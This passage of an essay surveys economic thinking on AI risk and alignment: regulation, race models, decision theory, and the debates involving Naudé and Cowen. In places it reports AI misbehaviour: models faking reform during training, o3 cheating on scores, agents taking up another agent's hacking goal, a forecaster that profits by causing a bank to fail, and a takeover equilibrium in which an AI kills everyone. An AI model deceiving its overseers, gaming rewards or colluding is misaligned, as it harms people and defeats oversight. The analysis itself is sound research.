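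**Liability and insurance.** Courts could make developers pay for harm they cause, but a company worth £200 billion couldn't pay for a £10 trillion disaster, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes, because insurers would insist on minimum safety measures. If the developer in the first example needed £1.5 trillion of cover, skipping the tests would gain it £10 billion but add £15 billion to a fair premium. This works only if insurers can measure the risk and pay such a claim.

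In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of $10 million that American government agencies typically place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per person. His central estimate is that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk over about a decade, even if it ignores future generations. This estimate relies on a guess that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the risk that spending can remove. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero. For comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

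**Audits.** In September 2026 six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, audits can reduce risk by increasing safety work, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 per cent, lowers the modelled chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

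**Coordination.** Also in September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the heads of several rival companies soon backed the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Competition law normally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back production, so companies might need an exemption to slow down together. A company that stayed out of the agreement, perhaps in another country, could still take the lead.

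### The case against restrictions

Customers already punish some unsafe products. If a company's AI deletes files or leaks secrets, they can switch to a competitor. Suppose a hasty firm in the two-firm race lost a third of its winnings this way. Against a careful rival, it would then expect 48, slightly less than the 50 it would get by being careful. If the lost customers all went to the careful rival, that rival would expect 32 instead of 8, and being careful would be the better choice whatever the other firm did. But customers can respond only to problems they notice, so they would have no warning of a catastrophe that wasn't preceded by smaller accidents. They also have less reason to leave if the harm falls on someone else.

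Restrictions can also protect the companies that are already ahead, as critics of the September proposals warned. A £20 million audit costs 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns £20 billion, but 20 per cent for one that earns £100 million. Exempting small firms would help, but an agreed slowdown would still give the leaders more time to profit from their lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is usually safer with fewer competitors. However, less competition might also raise prices for customers, and it would give a few companies more power.

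Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. Jones considers an AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. In a world of eight billion people, it would prevent 40 million deaths a year. If we count only people alive now, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The common rule in Gan's model lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 17 points for each year of delay. But if the risk at full speed were only 1 per cent, a delay of more than two years would lead to more deaths than it could be expected to prevent.

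## Who stresses the link with economics, and who plays it down?

Economists who model AI races and extinction risk call their work economics. The origin of alignment's older ideas is harder to settle, because researchers who use the same theorems credit different fields for them.

### Microeconomics or rational agency?

Omohundro was the most explicit about the link with economics. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he predicted that self-improving systems would converge on a design that "arises from von Neumann's foundational work on microeconomics". The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* refers to "economic utility functions" and "rational economic behavior". His 2008 talk also credited Robert Aumann with extending von Neumann's theory in the early 1960s. But Aumann's work from those years also includes the theory of incomplete preferences, which critics later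 used against the claim that capable AIs must become maximisers.

Yudkowsky borrowed Omohundro's example of circular preferences but not his label. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he introduced expected utility as a formalism "that some people invented to talk about making decisions", and asked why an AI should care that academics like it. He never mentioned economics, although his examples involve a hospital budget, opportunity costs and a market-maker's prices. He called the Allais paradox a famous psychology experiment, though Allais was an economist. The omission suits his argument that any agent that doesn't waste what it values will look like a maximiser, whatever a particular discipline assumes. He probably wasn't hiding the link, since LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an entry on the website he founded, credits von Neumann's microeconomics.

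Yudkowsky (2013) was also happy to name economics when writing about investment. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asked how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes to itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where growth depends on how many more neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If each improvement leads to half of another, the total gain is only twice the first. If each leads to more than one, the gains keep growing. He thought this problem was "more like existing economics" than physics or computer science, because a rational agent invests wherever it expects the highest return.

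His colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of alignment research, looked outside economics for their foundations. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) credited philosophers with the study of how to make good decisions and mentioned von Neumann and Morgenstern in a footnote. They named economics as one of several fields that use causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action only by what it would cause.

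One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples shows why they wanted something different. An AI has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher can predict its behaviour perfectly from its source code. The researcher could release a virus that would cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the AI paid $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so an AI that follows causal decision theory pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory under which the AI would refuse, because the researcher would not have released the virus if refusal were certain.

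Economists call this a commitment problem, and Thomas Schelling wrote about such threats in 1960. A standard assumption in game theory, subgame perfection, rules out any threat or refusal that a player would abandon when the time came. In its research agenda, UK AISI asks whether this assumption is too narrow for AIs that can prove they are committed, perhaps by sharing some of their code.

UK AISI lists the study of agents that read each other's code under economic theory and game theory, while Levine, a mathematician, covers it under logic and game theory. He describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots do cooperate, according to a theorem by Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and four others. The choice of label seems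 to depend more on an author's intended readers than on the mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein called the label "decision theory" secondary.

Thornley writes that "we borrow from philosophy and economics to do AI engineering." But he uses the theory differently from Omohundro, who wanted to predict what AIs would become. Thornley wants to train an agent to meet a few simple conditions and then prove what else it will do. Under his definition of preference, which resembles the one in revealed preference theory, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and has no preference if it chooses at random. This use of economics is easier to defend because it doesn't assume that AIs will come to obey the axioms without such training.

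### Does the economic frame narrow the field?

Tan and colleagues' argument against aligning AI to preferences, described earlier, is the broadest objection to thinking about alignment in economic terms. Others doubt the usefulness of particular economic ideas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argued that economists' work on incomplete contracts could guide the design of rewards. In *Economics and AI Risk*, a research agenda for economists, Siegmann (2023) agreed that the comparison with contracts shows why alignment is hard, but wrote that "it hasn't helped us so far" in solving the problem.

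One reason is that training changes an AI's preferences. Siegmann compared it to a re-education camp, where prisoners may fake their reform, or behave well inside and badly once they leave. Contract theory barely covers either case. Siegmann still thought the skills economists learn from studying contracts could be useful.

Siegmann was also unsure how far Goodhart's law applied to language models, suggesting that the worry had "lost a lot of teeth" while developers trained them mainly on human feedback. The law would probably still apply to AIs rewarded for outcomes, such as passing a test. This idea from economics has become more useful since 2023, because developers now use such rewards much more and models such as o3 have cheated to get higher scores.

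### Naudé's small worlds

The economist Wim Naudé complained in 2023 that his profession had contributed little to alignment. He quoted Gans, who had called the idea of losing control of an AI "profoundly economic" and noted that economists had mostly ignored it. One exception was the economist Hanson, who in 2008 held an online debate with Yudkowsky, whom MIRI introduced as an AI theorist, about whether AIs would be able to improve themselves.

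Naudé suggested that economists could study instrumental goals, AIs whose goals change and groups of AIs whose goals conflict. As an example of relevant work, he cited an economist who trained simulated agents to decide how much to save. Agents that had learned in a poor environment saved badly in a rich one, and vice versa. AI researchers worry about the same kind of failure when a system leaves its training environment.

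But Naudé also argued that the economists' own theory makes alignment less pressing. Savage had distinguished small worlds, where you can consider everything that might happen before you act, from large worlds, where you have to deal with some things as they arise. A program that plays draughts is in a small world, but an AI that manages a paperclip factory is in a large one, because nobody can list every strike, invention or lawsuit that might affect it.

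Naudé argues that expected utility theory works well only in small worlds, and that AI systems built on it can therefore operate only in small worlds, with the data and algorithms that people give them. Naudé concludes that worries about alignment "may lose urgency" and that the remaining problems are better described as safety issues. In *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer version of the argument, Naudé calls existential risk from AI "still science fiction" but urges economists to study it anyway.

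The argument is weakest where it moves from the theory to the machines. An AI can act in a large world even if its designers relied on expected utility, and if the theory is a poor guide there, that is a reason for more concern.

Naudé counted chatbots among the systems in small worlds, which was reasonable in early 2023. Thornley notes that by 2025, AIs could operate a computer by clicking, typing and searching as a person would. Levine reports that in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, not a human's.

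An AI can behave badly even in a simple environment. OpenAI's boat-racing AI played a video game with fixed rules, but its designers had still given it the wrong goal, so the problem is the same whether it is called "safety" or "alignment".

Naudé is still right that a capable AI may not be able to act as an ideal maximiser if the real world is large. This is another reason to doubt the paperclip maximiser as a forecast, but an AI can do great harm without being an ideal maximiser.

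### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen blamed the alignment researchers instead. On the podcast EconTalk in 2023, he said that in about 20 years of serious discussion of existential risk from AI, "there isn't a single model done." He invited people worried about the risk to publish models so that others could examine the assumptions.

Taken literally, this was wrong. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled the race to build AI in 2013, and Gans had published his model of a paperclip AI as an economics working paper in 2018. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had presented a formal model of Omohundro's arguments. They described those arguments as "primarily philosophical" despite his references to microeconomics. But people in the field had made similar complaints. Yudkowsky quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who in 2010 had pointed out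 "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a blog post, answered Cowen with a version of a textbook model. In it, several consumers each own some of every good, always want more of everything and trade at prices that balance supply and demand. Nobody produces anything. One consumer is a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it can kill the others and take what they own.

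The post's theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. If it kills everyone, it owns all the goods, and at some set of prices it would choose to keep exactly those. If it spares people, it can't end up with more of anything. The author allows that the AI might do just as well by sparing people if it would get everything it wants anyway, but the model's assumptions rule this out, because people start with some goods and would always keep or buy something the AI also wants.

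The author admits adding the option to kill "feels almost like cheating". The model doesn't cover whether an AI could kill everyone, and it assumes the AI has a goal that makes killing worthwhile. The author discusses both points separately, along with the objection that current language models aren't maximisers. One suggestion is to give AIs goals they can fully satisfy without violence, but the author expects such AIs to lose out to less restrained ones.

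One reader wanted the model to include what people can produce, which could reverse the result. Suppose an AI could seize 100 tonnes of steel now, or trade peacefully and receive 10 tonnes a year for ever. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, trading is worth 10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 tonnes and seizing the steel is worth 100. But if robots could produce 6 tonnes a year after the seizure, seizing would be worth 100 + 6 ÷ 0.05 = 220 tonnes. The answer then depends on how well machines can replace people, which the original model leaves out.

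The post gives Cowen the model he asked for and states its assumptions openly, but it should do little to change a sceptic's mind, because it assumes that an AI could overpower everyone and would want to, which are the main points in dispute.

Ely and Szentes come closer to answering Cowen, because the self-copying machines in their paper leave people with nothing to consume even though no AI has the option to kill. Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen writes with Alex Tabarrok, posted the paper's abstract in October 2023, a few months after his complaint.

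### Economists join in

When Siegmann wrote the 2023 agenda, economists had begun to study whether and how fast to develop AI. Siegmann cited Jones and an early version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, but noted that academic work on governing AI development was often missing. In the part on controlling AI, Siegmann relied more on computer scientists and Alignment Forum posts, and suggested that economists study conflict between AIs, ways to combine people's preferences, and rewards for forecasting.

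Forecasting is one area where economists could contribute. A common way to encourage honest forecasts is to give the forecaster a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Normally the forecaster does best by reporting its true belief. But suppose an AI forecasts whether a bank will fail, and people act on the forecast. If it forecasts 50 per cent and that is the true chance, its expected penalty is 0.25. If it forecasts 100 per cent, depositors panic, the bank fails and the penalty is zero. The scoring rule therefore rewards the AI for causing the failure.

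UK AISI included the same problem in the agenda for its Alignment Project, a fund for outside research that it launched in 2025. The agenda has a section on economic theory and game theory, covering what AIs choose to reveal, how to manage AIs with unknown abilities, how limited reasoning affects behaviour and how to stop AIs from colluding.

For the first of these topics, UK AISI recommends Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's theory of persuasion, published in 2011. Suppose an AI reviews programs for a company that approves any program at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, and 30 per cent of the programs are safe. If the AI recommends every safe program and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones, it recommends 60 per cent of all programs, and half of those are unsafe. The company approves them all, even if it knows exactly how the AI decides. UK AISI asks whether designers could get more information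 out of such an AI, for example by limiting the form of its messages.

The agenda lists research questions the institute hoped to fund, not the awards it made, so it doesn't show how much of the money went to economists. But economists such as Bergemann and Pinter were publishing on alignment by 2026.

### How could anyone measure the influence?

Authors' own accounts of what influenced them are weak evidence, and their references and acknowledgements add only a little. Gans thanked both Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell for comments on his 2018 paper, so at least some economists and alignment researchers were reading each other's drafts. Naudé cited several posts from the Alignment Forum. But Omohundro's paper and Soares and Fallenstein's appeared at conferences on artificial general intelligence, while those by Gans and Naudé appeared in economists' working-paper series, where AI researchers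 were less likely to see them.

These few papers are also a poor sample, because they stand out for what they say about economics. A better study would take a large random sample of alignment papers, record what their authors had studied, count the papers' references to economics, and check how often the people who train AI systems cite economists. No such study seems to exist.

Even a careful count could mislead, because it would omit the unlabelled economics in Yudkowsky's essay. A paper that cites contract theory for a passing comparison would also count as much as one that uses its theorems.
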